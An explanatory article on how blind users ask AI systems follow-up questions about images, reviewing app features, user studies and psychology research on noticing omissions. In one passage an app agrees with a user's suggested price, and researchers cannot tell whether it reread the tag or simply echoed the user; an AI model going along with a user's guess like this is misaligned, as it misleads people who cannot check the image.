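# Follow-up questions as a remedy for what AI image descriptions leave out

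## What is follow-up questioning of an image description, and what is it meant to repair?

Follow-up questioning means asking an AI system about a picture after hearing the system describe it. Blind people and people with low vision use it on photos that friends send them, images in web pages and apps, and whatever is in front of a phone camera. Makers of these tools present it as the remedy for descriptions that are accurate but leave out what the listener needed.

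### Why a true description leaves things out

Most blind people use a computer or phone through a screen reader, a program that speaks the contents of the screen aloud or sends them to a braille display. For images, it has traditionally relied on alt text, a short description that the page or app's author attaches to the image, but many authors don't provide any. Google still recommends detailed alt text for every image and offers AI descriptions to fill the gaps (Android Developers Blog, 2024).

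AI image descriptions come from a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. The first description is the text the model gives before the user has asked anything.

Every first description leaves something out, whether a person or a model wrote it. A describer could write endless true sentences about a photo of a kitchen, on the colour of the tiles, the time on the oven clock, the date on the milk carton or how close the kettle stands to the edge, but has to pick a few. Spoken descriptions have to be even more selective, because a listener cannot skim and each extra sentence takes time. Freedom Scientific's *Picture Smart AI* lists what one such tool may mention: how many people there are, what they look like and are doing, landmarks, the colour of the sky or grass, the layout of a chart, and any text on a sign. That list is sensible for a listener with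 no particular purpose, but listeners usually have one. An omission is something visible in the picture that would matter to the user but that the description does not mention, so what counts as an omission depends on the user's purpose.

Xie, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance*, interviewed 14 visually impaired users of Be My AI, an app that describes photos. In one example, the app recognised a thermostat on the wall but left out the temperature setting. The description was accurate but didn't help anyone who wanted to turn the heating up.

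### One exchange, step by step

Google's *New AI and accessibility updates across Android, Chrome and more* announced a feature for asking questions about images in TalkBack, the screen reader on Android phones. In its example, a friend texts a photo of a new guitar. Suppose the photo shows the friend on a sofa with the guitar on his knee and a packed suitcase by the door behind him.

The user moves the screen reader to the picture and requests a description. The app sends the picture to a vision-language model, typically with the developer's standing instruction to describe it. The model generates its reply a word or so at a time, for example "a smiling man on a grey sofa, holding an acoustic guitar." In Be My AI, the user hears nothing until the reply is complete, because receiving it word by word would work poorly with a screen reader, as Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI* explains. The user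 then asks a follow-up question by voice or keyboard, such as what make the guitar is, and the model answers with the name on the headstock.

The model normally retains nothing between those two replies. The conversation seems continuous because the surrounding software sends the model the picture again at each turn, along with the first description, any earlier questions and answers, and the new question. This lets a follow-up question repair an omission, since the second reply can draw on anything visible in the photo, including details the first reply skipped. A chat based on the description alone could only rearrange what was already in it. However, the software also sends back any mistake in the first description, which can affect later replies. Questions also can't reveal what the photo doesn't show. If the headstock is out of frame, the user needs another picture, which Be My AI accepts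 in the same chat.

### From one question to a conversation

People were asking questions about photos before AI models could describe them. *VizWiz* (Bigham, Jayant and colleagues, 2010) presented an iPhone app with which a blind person took one photo, spoke one question and waited for replies from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In a field trial with 11 blind users, the first answer took a little over two minutes on average, and a question cost about seven cents for an average of 3.3 answers. The researchers argued that questions let users select the information they wanted. Text-recognition software could read out a whole menu, but users couldn't ask it for the price of the cheapest salad.

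VizWiz users began by asking a question about a photo they had taken, without first getting a description, and the answer addressed that question directly. But they had to aim the camera at something they could not see. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, built a research dataset from the app's records, which held 72,205 questions from four years of use. Sighted workers judged about 28% of the questions in the dataset unanswerable because the photo was blurred or dark, a finger covered the lens, or the object was not in the picture. The person asking had no way to check for these problems.

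VizWiz also sent each question to different workers, who knew nothing of the one before. In *Answering Visual Questions with Conversational Crowd Assistants*, Lasecki, Thiha and colleagues searched the 1,374 questions that users sent in March 2013 for runs of three or more related questions, each within ten minutes of the last. Nearly 18% of all questions belonged to such runs. A run took ten minutes on average, compared with 98 seconds for a single question and its answer. Many users at first sent a second photo with the words "How about now?", as if the worker would remember the first, but later learned to repeat the whole question every time.

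The 18% figure includes people who asked the same question again because the first photo had missed the label, so it measures a need for continuity more than a wish for omitted detail. It may also be too low, since people who failed to get answers tended to stop using the app.

Lasecki and colleagues built Chorus:View in response. It streamed live video from the phone to several workers at once, who agreed on replies in a shared chat and stayed for the whole session. Ten blind users tried to find a product's expiry date and, in a second task, to identify a package of food and then get its cooking instructions. Within a ten-minute limit, they completed 95% of these trials with Chorus:View and 40% with VizWiz. Chorus:View introduced live video, teamwork and memory of earlier questions together, so the study cannot separate the effect of conversation from that of live video.

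Xie and colleagues note that automatic image describers did not take follow-up questions before large vision-language models. That changed in 2023 with Be My Eyes, a Danish startup that had until then connected blind people with sighted volunteers. In March, its *Introducing Be My AI (formerly Virtual Volunteer)* (2023) announced an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, and in September its *Announcing ‘Be My AI’* (2023) announced the assistant's public beta. The user takes a picture, receives a detailed description and can then ask for more.

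In VizWiz, the exchange opened with the user's question. Existing tools reverse that order. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed pattern in which an image is followed by a lengthy description and then optional questions. The system therefore produces its longest text before it has any information about what the user wants, and the user's questions come afterwards to repair the description.

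Some tools initially offered image descriptions but not follow-up questions. In an early review, the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) found that Microsoft's Seeing AI app could get a fuller description from GPT-4 at the press of a button but could not yet take a follow-up question.

### Where users can ask in December 2026

The screen readers on both main phone systems, and a leading one for Windows, now let users ask follow-up questions about an image. In Be My AI, an "Ask more" button after the description opens a chat where the user can type questions, add photos or call a sighted volunteer. On a desktop computer, the chat opens automatically after the first description, according to Be My Eyes.

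On Android, TalkBack users press "Ask Gemini" (Gemini is Google's model) to ask a follow-up question. Google's *What's new with TalkBack 16.0* says the feature is limited to English. Android users can also speak or type follow-ups in Image Q&A, part of Google's Lookout app (Android, *Explore your world with vision tools*). On Windows, the JAWS screen reader gained AI descriptions in March 2024 and questions two months later. Top Tech Tidbits' *JAWS Power Tip* (2024) states that questions were added so users could get details that the initial description may not have covered. Freedom Scientific's *JAWS 30th Anniversary Training* (2026) teaches descriptions and questions together.

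Apple followed in May, when it announced more detailed image descriptions for VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader, and the ability to ask questions about the camera view (Apple, 2026). According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27, the current system, users can ask about images, the whole screen and their surroundings on an iPhone 15 Pro or a later model that supports Apple's AI features. One setting partly returns to the VizWiz approach, in which the user's purpose came first. When the user points the camera at something, the phone automatically submits a default question, "What is this?", which a user who always wants to know the same thing can replace with their own.

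Some blind people now use wearable cameras as well as phones. Two of the 11 blind participants in a study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues listed Meta's glasses among the assistive tools they used.

### The case for letting the user ask

Supporters argue that no fixed text suits every purpose. A shopper wants to know how a jacket fastens, while a newspaper reader wants to know who is wearing it. Alt text is written once, for strangers, and making it longer helps some of them but slows down the rest. Older ways of supplying more detail on request, such as the longdesc attribute, which linked a web image to a long description, still left the writer to decide what to include. Follow-up questions let the listener decide. Michael Buckley, the chief executive of Be My Eyes, makes this claim without qualification in OpenAI's *Be My Eyes*: "whatever the user wants or needs, they can re-prompt the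 tool".

Users also give social reasons for asking an AI. In comments AFB collected, one person liked being able to ask Be My AI anything "without it getting tired of answering", and another preferred it to a volunteer for sensitive topics. A sighted helper's patience limits how much a blind person feels free to ask, and software removes that limit.

Follow-up questions sometimes do what their supporters promise. One participant in the study by Xie and colleagues asked Be My AI what the arrow on a dial was pointing at, and could then adjust the dial accurately. Another gave up on the app and called a volunteer about a thermostat. The volunteer read out the setting, asked what temperature she wanted and talked her through the turn. Both participants succeeded, but the volunteer also came up with the question, which app users have to do themselves.

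### The four steps of recovery

Recovery means that the user correctly learns something the first description omitted. It takes four steps, and if any step fails, the omission remains.

Follow-up questioning depends on the user suspecting that something was left out. A user who hears that there is a thermostat knows it has a setting, and one who hears about a friend's new guitar can wonder about the make. These are cued omissions, because the description, the user's goal or ordinary knowledge gives a reason to ask. If the description mentions only a man on a sofa, a suitcase by the door is an uncued omission, because nothing in the description suggests it is there. The suitcase may still matter more to the user than the guitar does.

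The user then has to ask a question that brings out the missing detail, and wording matters even when the helpers are human. Lasecki and colleagues found that when the expiry date on a package was out of view, asking for the date drew replies such as "Can't see", while asking for help finding it drew advice to turn the box over. Google's guitar example includes a broader question, asking what else is in the image. That might bring up the suitcase even if the user didn't suspect anything was missing, but because the question doesn't mention the suitcase, the model could omit it again.

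The answer to a follow-up question has to be correct. A false answer, often called a hallucination, states something that the picture does not support. An abstention, in which the system says that it cannot or will not give the information, leaves the user aware of the gap, whereas a false answer may fill it with a wrong belief. Be My Eyes warned of hallucinations when it opened Be My AI to the public, and its help page tells users not to rely on the app for medicine bottles or dosages. Apple rules out use in high-risk situations and for navigation.

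Finally, the user has to believe the answer. A user who has caught the system making errors may dismiss a correct answer, which leaves the omission unrepaired. Trusting the system more does not solve this, because it also makes false answers more convincing. A user who cannot see the picture needs another way to check answers, such as taking a second photo or asking a volunteer.

Since each step depends on the ones before it, their chances multiply:

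P(recovery) = s × q × c × b

The chance that follow-up questioning recovers an omitted detail is s × q × c × b, where s is the chance that the user suspects the gap, q the chance that a user who suspects it asks a question that reaches it, c the chance that such a question gets a correct answer, and b the chance that the user believes that answer. With an invented value of 0.9 for each, recovery succeeds about 66% of the time. If s falls to 0.1, as it easily might for a suitcase in the background, recovery cannot exceed 10% however good the model is. Tests that give a model a ready-made question, as those on the VizWiz dataset do, provide evidence about c but don't measure s, q or b.

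## What do blind users ask after the first description, and how much effort does it take?

Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues studied what people ask in daily life by having 11 blind participants use Be My AI for ten days and share their conversations. Four were totally blind and seven were legally blind, which can include having some sight. Their average age was 42, nine were women, and none reported extensive knowledge of AI.

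### Eleven people, ten days, 363 conversations

The study began with a lab session in which participants used Be My AI for five tasks: reading an error message on a laptop, finding the exit door from an unfamiliar hallway, checking the nutrition facts on a box of soup mix, finding the same box somewhere in the lab, and finding a personal item such as their keys. During the session, the researchers taught them five ways to steer the system. They could say whether a reply had helped, ask for more or less detail, state their purpose, give reasons for what they wanted, or describe the appearance of the object they were looking for. The researchers told participants that Be My AI did not save these preferences between sessions.

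The diary followed a day or two later. For the first three days, the researchers suggested things to try, such as household objects, poor lighting and unfamiliar places. For the other seven, participants chose their own occasions, but they were to submit at least 25 interactions, each a whole conversation starting with a photo, and keep experimenting with ways to guide the system. They submitted 363 interactions, between 22 and 48 per person, usually with a note on what they had wanted. In a final interview, a researcher went back over the conversations with them. Each participant received $300 for an estimated 15 hours.

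The research group has published 408 of the 418 conversations from the lab and the diary as IAM Lab's *Ask & Prompt Dataset*, which includes the photos, the text, and notes on the user's goal and circumstances. The group withheld the other ten at participants' request.

Training, payment and a quota all encourage people to ask more than they otherwise would, so the Be My AI diary is better evidence of what people ask than of how often. About 90% of its interactions contained some text from the user. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) reports that participants in a separate diary study, using a research app called VisionPal, started a conversation in 68% of entries, although the first description there was only one sentence long.

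### From "What is this?" to the colour of the pillows

Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues sorted the diary interactions by kind of question and compared the result with figures for VizWiz, an older app in which the user's question came first. The VizWiz figures come from a random sample of 495 questions that Brady, Zhong and colleagues sorted in *Investigating the Appropriateness of Social Network Question Asking* (2013).

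| What the user wanted | Be My AI diary, share of interactions (Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues) | VizWiz, share of questions (Brady, Zhong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| A description of a scene or of an object's appearance | 40.38% | 26% |
| Text read aloud | 20.33% | 23% |
| The location of something | 9.62% | no such category |
| An object identified by name or type | 8.79% | 44% |
| Something the photos could not answer | 5.49% | 7% |

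The diary column falls short of 100% because it counts interactions, some of which contained no question.

Identification dropped from 44% to under 9%. The researchers attribute this to Be My AI's first description, which usually names the object before the user can ask. A second VizWiz sample makes this plausible. *Visual Challenges in the Everyday Lives of Blind People* (Brady, Morris and colleagues, 2013) classed 41% of 1,000 questions as identification. In 58% of those, or roughly 24% of all the questions, the user gave no information about the object, as in "What is this?", and almost any first description will include an attempt at an answer. In another 32% of the identification questions, users already knew roughly what they were holding and wanted a detail that a general description may well miss, such as whether the Pepsi was diet or regular.

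The comparison is loose because one column counts single questions from an app with thousands of users, while the other counts whole conversations from 11 people. The categories are also hard to apply consistently. When a second person re-sorted 50 questions from the larger VizWiz sample, agreement between the two sorters was 0.425 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect (Cohen's kappa). Still, this inconsistency is unlikely to account for a fivefold drop. The diary instructions for the first day even told participants to try identifying objects around the house, which should have raised the share if the descriptions had not already identified those objects.

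Requests for description, the largest group, include very different questions. One participant asked for a picture in a screenshot "in the greatest possible detail". Another asked whether anyone was sitting on a bench. After Be My AI mentioned several decorative pillows on a sofa, a third asked what colour they were.

The pillow question depends on the first description, which mentioned the pillows but not their colour. If the description had stopped at "a sofa", the user would have had no particular reason to ask about pillows. Many follow-up questions fill in cued omissions like this one, where the description names an object and the user asks for its colour, label or position.

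Users' own knowledge can also prompt questions. Someone photographing a yogurt knows that it has an expiry date, even if the description doesn't mention one. *Beyond Visual Perception* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a later account of the interviews with 14 Be My AI users, also draws on 50 of the app's image descriptions, some from participants and some from social media. In one of these, a user had photographed eggs in a frying pan. Be My AI counted the eggs and mentioned a broken yolk, but not shell. She asked whether there was any, and it reported a small piece near the bottom left of the broken yolk, which told her where to start removing it. Anyone who has cracked an egg knows to check for shell, so she didn't need the description to prompt the question.

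The 40.38% doesn't measure how often users asked without a cue from the description or their own purpose, because the category combines an open request for everything in the picture with a specific question about a pillow. Only the open request has much chance of revealing something the user had no cue to ask about.

Location questions are a new category. Participants asked for help finding the TV remote, or how far away a dumpster was and on which side, even though Be My Eyes says in its terms of service that the app is not meant as a mobility aid. Be My AI tended to give positions within the picture, such as "top left of the image", which are hard to use for someone who cannot see where the picture's edges are. Participants wanted positions relative to their own body or a familiar landmark. One woman worked around this by telling the app that her next photo would show her hand touching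 a bottle, and asking whether to move it left, right, up or down.

The mix of questions would probably differ for images on the web. More than 80% of the diary interactions took place indoors, and many concerned things the user could touch. Naik, Potts and Kreiss (2023), in *Context-VQA*, told online crowd workers what kind of website an image came from and asked what someone who had only a description of it would want to know. "Who" questions were 2.8 times as common as average for social media images, and "where" questions twice as common for travel images. The workers were guessing what other people would want to know, so their questions can't be treated as those of blind users, but they suggest that the mix of questions depends on where an image appears.

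### Most conversations were short

To look for patterns in the diary, Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues divided the interactions into three groups using k-means clustering, a method that groups similar items automatically. They based the grouping on the number of conversational rounds in each interaction and whether the participant reported success.

The largest group contains 286 interactions (79%), all short and all successful by the user's account. Their median length was two rounds. The first description appears to count as one round, so a typical success took a single message from the user, which was not always a question. One woman photographed the view from an aeroplane window, liked the description and thanked the app, whose reply completed the second round.

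Another 53 interactions, or 15%, ended without success after a median of three rounds. Usually the photo didn't show what the user needed. A participant who wanted the directions for a razor took three photos of the box, none of which showed the instructions, and gave up after four rounds. Users seldom tried the steering techniques in these interactions. The researchers suspect that users thought the problem probably couldn't be fixed within that conversation.

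The remaining 24 conversations (7%) were long and had mixed results, with a median of 10.5 rounds and a maximum of 21. One participant found the ranch dressing in her refrigerator after ten rounds, and had kept going because the answers seemed right. Steering was most common in these conversations, but the diary can't show whether it helped with hard tasks or simply accumulated as the tasks went on.

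About four in five interactions ended quickly with a satisfied user, and most of the failures ended quickly too. These counts are more informative than the clusters, which do not show that short conversations work better. Reported success was one of the two variables used to form the clusters, so a group of short successes was likely to appear. The failures came from only about half of the participants, and the long conversations from six, so a few people's habits or unusually difficult tasks could have shaped either group.

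### Ten words in, 160 words out

Users typed or dictated very little. In the diary, they contributed a median of 10 words per interaction, compared with 160 from Be My AI. In the lab, the medians were 20 and 242. At the high end, one diary interaction contained 258 words from the user, and among those with the longest user input, Be My AI's replies ran to as many as 1,383 words.

Hearing 160 words takes 48 seconds at 200 words a minute. Many screen reader users listen faster, and speeds vary so much that the researchers did not try to estimate time. Still, the word counts show that typing ten words on a phone takes less effort than listening through 160 for the wanted detail.

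Follow-up questions give users more to listen to. Be My AI's first description averaged 85 words in conversations that ended there. When users went on to type up to 60 words, its side of the conversation averaged 207 words, which suggests that its answers to follow-up questions were wordy too.

Six of the 11 participants objected strongly to having to sit through a general description before they could ask a question. Be My AI did not let them send one with the first photo, so they had to use a follow-up to ask what they had wanted to know from the start. One participant, who had been looking for her keys in an unfamiliar room, said the app gave her "a bunch of information that I did not want". Another said she would rather ask how much protein a product contained before photographing it. Apple's replaceable default question for the iPhone camera removes the wait for someone who always wants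 to know the same thing, but it doesn't help with a question that comes up once.

Some participants learned to shorten the replies. One repeatedly told Be My AI to describe a single thing "and nothing else around it". Another, looking for her TV remote in a hurry, would have been happy to hear only that it was not in the picture, so that she could take the next photo sooner.

Short, narrow answers can leave out things a user needs to know. In the lab, one woman looking for the soup box asked whether any cups of liquid stood near it, because she didn't want to knock one over. An answer only about the soup would not have mentioned any cups, and a user who hadn't thought to ask would have reached for the box without a warning. The same people valued long descriptions when finding their way around the unfamiliar lab and short ones when looking for something at home under time pressure.

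### What gets in the way of asking

Eleven of the 14 users Xie and colleagues interviewed had used Be My AI's "Ask more" button to match outfits, check make-up, get recipes, read text or find out what a pet was doing. Seven praised the freedom it gave them. But users complained that the system could not tell from a photo why they had taken it. "Be My AI loves to make general descriptions," one said, "and it doesn't know what to focus on." Six had this problem with washing machines and thermostats.

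According to Xie and colleagues, when the system misses the user's intention, the user has to remember what the app has already mentioned, work out what is still missing, and ask a narrower question. They call this a cognitive burden, and it probably is one, but they inferred it from the conversations and did not measure it. Asking again does not always help. One participant wanted the centre piece of a nine-piece puzzle and asked Be My AI for more information about it. The app told her that it was square, as were many of the others, and she turned to a relative. The interviews took place before March 2024 and concerned an early version of the app, so they are weak evidence about what current models can infer. However, the complaint about general descriptions came up again in the later diary study.

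Users can avoid some of this work by stating their purpose. During the soup task, one participant first asked how many grams of protein the product contained. With some coaching, she changed this to "I follow a low carb diet. Is this a good food for me?" The second version lets the system select the relevant figures, including ones she might not have thought to request. In interviews after the diary, eight of the 11 participants said they liked this technique. One found that Be My AI applied his stated purpose to photos he added later, so he didn't have to repeat it.

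Even so, plain questions remained the most common approach, both in the lab and at home. One participant compared using the app to googling something, and said she forgot about the techniques when she wanted information. These participants mostly just asked questions even though they had been taught to steer the system, so users without that training will probably do the same.

Some wordings also require visual knowledge that a blind user may not have. Ten of the 11 participants liked the idea of describing an object so that the app could find it, as in "the sanitizer has the blue cap", but they did this in only 6.61% of diary interactions. One woman was not sure what her own keychain looked like. Another, looking for a box of Pop-Tarts, could say only that they were "maybe strawberry flavor".

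In 5.49% of the diary interactions, the photos never contained the answer to the user's question. In another 10.44%, the first photo was inadequate but a later one solved the problem. Participants who asked Be My AI how to take a better picture got general advice, such as holding the phone steady or making sure the room was well lit, when the problem was that the label was out of frame. Bottles were especially difficult. One participant tried many angles and distances, asked for help, and never got a readable photo.

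Some blind people used to hold back questions because they did not want to bother others, a concern that an app avoids. Brady, Zhong and colleagues surveyed 191 blind people about asking questions of their social network contacts. About one in six of those on Facebook or Twitter had deliberately limited how many they asked, most often to avoid imposing on people. A VizWiz user quoted by Brady, Morris and colleagues wanted to know whether the workers got paid, "Because I feel bad asking all these questions". Asking an app still takes time and can be awkward. Many VisionPal participants skipped the chat because they did not want to prompt the app repeatedly or dictate questions in public.

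### What a reported success leaves out

By their own judgment, the diary's users got what they wanted in nearly all the interactions that ended with the first description, in 83% of those where they typed up to 60 words, and in 78% of those where they typed more.

This is a serious weakness when judging follow-up questions as a remedy for omissions, because an interaction can count as a success even if the user never notices that something was left out. A user who asks what make a friend's new guitar is and hears the right name would report success, even if Be My AI never mentioned the suitcase by the door. Interactions with no follow-up are the hardest to interpret, because users ask nothing both when the description covers everything and when it leaves out something they have no reason to suspect.

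Undetected errors also count as successes. When Be My AI gave the expiry date on a bag of salad as February 2024, the participant knew the salad could not be that old. When it priced a dog bed at $699.90, another participant asked whether the tag said $69.99, and the app agreed. The researchers could not tell whether it had processed the picture again or simply repeated the participant's suggestion. Both participants could check the answers against common sense. A few others accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, where they had nothing to compare the answers with.

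Participants may also have been polite about the app. In the lab, eight gave it positive feedback, including some who had not found the description very useful. One called a reply helpful although she could not find the exit door from the app's replies alone. The researchers suggest that people wanted to stay positive about the technology they were testing. The same politeness could have affected the diary responses.

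Most interactions also took place in favourable circumstances. Participants were in familiar surroundings in 87.9% of them and in no hurry in 84.8%, and 72.5% involved familiar items. People at home know roughly what should be in the picture, so they can notice omissions and mistakes more easily than they could in a stranger's kitchen or a railway station. The researchers could not say whether long or mistaken replies were part of the reason people used the app mostly in comfortable situations. If so, the diary leaves out many of the situations in which asking would have been hardest.

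The percentages are less exact than their two decimal places imply because there were only 11 participants. Each person contributed about 9% of the interactions on average, and the share of a participant's diary interactions that contained a question ranged from none to all.

The published dataset would allow a stricter test. Sighted reviewers could look at each photo and the user's stated goal, list the details that mattered for that goal, and check how many came up in the conversation. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues report no such comparison, so readers cannot tell from their success rates how many omissions went unnoticed.

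## Can people ask about something they do not know is in the picture?

To ask a question, a person usually needs some idea of what is missing. In Plato's *Meno*, Meno takes this further and argues that nobody can enquire into anything, because people who know a thing have no need to ask about it and people who don't know it can't tell what to ask. Petrie (1981), in *The Dilemma of Enquiry and Learning*, treats this dilemma as the basic puzzle of how learning is possible.

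Taken literally, the dilemma would rule out questions that people can ask. Someone can ask what is on the kitchen table without knowing that there is a knife on it, because the question covers whatever is there. But they need a reason to ask about the table, just as the user in the guitar example would need a reason to ask about the suitcase by the door.

In *The psychology of curiosity*, Loewenstein (1994) described curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when people perceive a gap in what they know or understand. If he is right, people who don't perceive a gap won't be curious to ask about it, however much the missing fact would matter to them.

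### Sixty students and a text editor

At a programming seminar for beginners, the beginners asked few questions and more experienced programmers dominated the discussion. This led Miyake and Norman to test, in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough* (1978), how background knowledge affects the questions people ask.

They recruited 60 psychology undergraduates who knew nothing about computers and spent 25 to 50 minutes teaching half of them three commands of a text editor. All 60 then read a manual for a different editor, one or two sentences at a time, and said aloud any questions that came to mind. The experimenter never answered, so that everyone had the same information. Half of each group got an easy manual in plain language that gave concrete examples first. The other half got a hard manual for experienced readers that opened with abstract explanations.

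On the easy manual, the untrained students asked 20.9 questions on average and the trained ones 6.5. On the hard manual, the trained students asked more, averaging 19.1 questions to the untrained students' 16.2. The untrained students with the hard manual also turned back to earlier pages about twice as often as those with the easy one. Miyake and Norman took this as a sign that the students with the hard manual were trying to follow the text but "simply did not know what they should ask".

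Norman later credited Miyake with the idea and the work, and wrote that anyone who has read the full title, which ends "to know what is not known", doesn't need to read the paper. The results are less clear-cut than the title suggests. Untrained students still asked 16 questions about material that was far too hard for them. The three-question gap between the groups on the hard manual was small compared with the variation within each group, and was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how many questions each student had asked while learning a board game beforehand. The reversal between the two manuals holds even without that adjustment.

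The students also had help that a blind user may lack, because the text they didn't understand was in front of them. A reader who had never heard of a buffer could still ask what a buffer was. Someone listening to a one-sentence description of a kitchen understands every word, so no unfamiliar term prompts them to ask about the broken glass it left out. The experiment therefore shows that knowledge affects the questions people ask about things they can tell they don't understand, but it is harder to ask about an omission that leaves no trace in the description.

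### Where cues come from

The cues that point to an omission often come from objects the description names. *SweeperBot* (2025) presents a tool that lets blind and low-vision people ask questions about 3D models. One participant struggled to think of questions until she had browsed the answers to an overview question, "What does the desk look like?" Another said an answer such as "it is brown" made further questions easier. In *Unseen City Canvases* (2026), a study of how blind and low-vision people want to learn about public art, a participant asked what the "city elements" in a short description were.

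Shortening a description therefore removes both information and the questions it would have prompted. If a system names two objects instead of five, the user doesn't learn about the other three and so doesn't know to ask about them.

Ordinary knowledge of places and products also gives people cues about what to ask. A participant in the lab session run by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues was looking for a way out of an unfamiliar hallway and, because exits in public buildings tend to have signs, could ask, "Where is the exit sign?" In the public art study, one person wanted to know whether anything stopped people from walking into an artwork, a sensible question about a large object in a street.

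The user's goal is also a cue. Someone who wants coffee has a reason to ask where the coffee machine is, even if nobody has mentioned one. Other senses help too. *Cripping AI* (2026), which argues for designing AI around disabled people's own experience, stresses that blind people use several senses and combine information from other people and tools. In their own kitchen, they may smell the soup and hear the gas, but a photo sent by text message has no smell or sound.

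Whether a description cues a user to ask about an omitted detail can depend on what the user already knows. A listener who knew that the friend with the guitar was leaving for the airport that evening might well ask whether he had packed. Cues also vary in strength. "There is a thermostat" strongly prompts a follow-up question, whereas "a tidy kitchen" only faintly suggests that something could be on the floor.

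### Why half the facts can feel like enough

A user could compensate for the lack of cues by suspecting that every description leaves something out. Psychological experiments suggest that people seldom do this unprompted.

In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) had 1,261 people in the United States read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up. Readers then recommended either merging the school with another or keeping it separate. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and the three arguments for one side only.

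People with about half the information considered it as adequate as the control group considered theirs, and felt equally competent to decide. They were slightly more confident in their recommendations, scoring 71 on a 100-point scale against the control group's 65. But people who had read only the case for a merger were 33 percentage points more likely than the control group to recommend one, and those who had read only the case for staying separate were 32 points less likely. When some of these readers then received the missing arguments, their recommendations as a group matched the control group's.

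These readers didn't think they knew everything. When asked to what extent they still had questions, every group averaged around the middle of the scale. But people who had read all seven points gave about the same rating as people who had read four, so the ratings didn't show how much was missing.

Gehlbach and colleagues expect some readers to find this obvious, since the participants could not have known that anyone had withheld arguments from them. That makes the experiment more relevant to image descriptions, because someone who hears about a man, a sofa and a guitar cannot know about the suitcase either.

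One explanation is that people treat the facts they have been given as the important ones. In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003) gave 171 students four comments about a bicycle. Some read about its frame, cornering, comfort and paintwork, others about its components, warranty, weight and ride. The students then listed the features that matter most in any bicycle. On average they named 2.25 of the features they had read about and 1.23 of those in the other set. The 18 students who knew a lot about bicycles showed no reliable difference.

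The same paper recounts a 1978 experiment in which people estimated how often various faults stop a car from starting. When three of the six faults were removed from the list, people gave more weight to the faults still listed, though they should have moved the missing faults' share to the category "all other problems".

The evidence on confidence is weaker. In an earlier study of cameras by some of the same researchers, people with low or moderate knowledge were as confident after reading about a few good features as after reading about many. In the 2003 experiments, the differences in confidence were too small to be reliable. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues suggest that people who overrate the information they have may stop looking for more too soon, but did not test this.

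Image descriptions could have the same effect. A user who has heard about cabinets, a stove and a table may think of questions only about those things. If so, the usual practice of giving the description first takes up listening time and also narrows what users ask. Someone who decides what to ask before taking the photo at least chooses the topics without the model's influence.

Prompting people to think about gaps does help. In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) report that asking people to list what they didn't know before rating their confidence substantially reduced overconfidence. But, as *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* points out, somebody has to alert them.

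None of these experiments involved image descriptions. Blind people have far more practice than most undergraduates at working from partial descriptions, which may make them more likely to suspect that something was left out. They also know kitchens and clothes well, so for everyday pictures they may be closer to the bicycle experts than to the other students, but they would be novices with a screenshot of an unfamiliar game.

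### What silence seems to mean

Listeners also draw conclusions from what a speaker doesn't mention. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation depends on shared expectations. One of them, the maxim of quantity, is that speakers give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. According to Sanbonmatsu and colleagues' summary of this work, listeners assume that speakers follow such rules. So when a friend describes a kitchen to a blind person and mentions nothing on the floor, the blind person can reasonably conclude that the floor is clear.

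How much the silence is worth depends on how reliably the describer would have spoken up. Let h be the chance that a kitchen has something dangerous on the floor, and m the chance that the describer mentions such a hazard when there is one. If the describer never invents hazards, then:

P(hazard | silence) = h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)]

Suppose the chance of a hazard, h, is 5%, and a friend would mention nine in ten hazards. If the friend mentions none, the chance that there is one falls to about 0.5%. If an app that mentions only two in ten says nothing about a hazard, the chance is still about 4%. A user who trusts the app's silence as much as the friend's will underestimate the danger nearly eightfold. These figures are invented, but the same kind of error arises whenever the app is less likely than the friend to mention what matters.

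There is good reason to expect that it would be. The friend knows the listener is barefoot and about to cross the room, while the app typically has only the picture and a standing instruction to describe it. Yet the app replies in the same fluent sentences a helpful person would use, which encourages the listener to interpret what it leaves out the same way.

Learning that a description can leave out something important would solve only part of the problem. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues doubt that conversational expectations fully explain their results, because experts presumably have the same expectations but were much less affected. They had also asked students for between four and eight important features, a hint that the four in the description might not be the most important. A user may know that an app doesn't follow the rules of conversation and still not think to ask about the floor.

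### One kitchen, six missing facts

Suppose a blind woman is staying at her brother's flat. Before making coffee, she photographs the kitchen from the doorway and gets this description: "A tidy kitchen with white cabinets, a pot on a gas stove, and a wooden table with two chairs." The description is accurate, but it leaves out six things in the photo that would matter to her.

| What the description leaves out | What might prompt her to ask | A question that would reach it |
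|---|---|---|
| The pot contains soup | The description mentions a pot | "What's in the pot?" |
| The burner under the pot is on | The description mentions a pot on a stove | "Is the stove on?" |
| The coffee machine is to the left of the sink | She wants coffee | "Where is the coffee machine?" |
| The fridge is next to the window | Kitchens usually have fridges | "Where is the fridge?" |
| There is broken glass on the floor by the table | Nothing in particular | "Is there anything on the floor?" |
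| A note on a cabinet door warns that the water is off until noon | Nothing in particular | "Is there any writing in the picture?" |

She could ask the first four questions, get four correct answers and still step on the glass, because each question is narrow. If she asks what is in the pot, the model will describe the soup and perhaps mention the burner, but it can answer correctly without mentioning anything else.

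The last two questions are as easy to phrase as the others. She can ask them without knowing about the glass or the note, so Meno's dilemma doesn't rule them out, but she has no reason to ask them this morning. If she always asked about the floor in unfamiliar rooms, she would find the glass without having suspected it was there.

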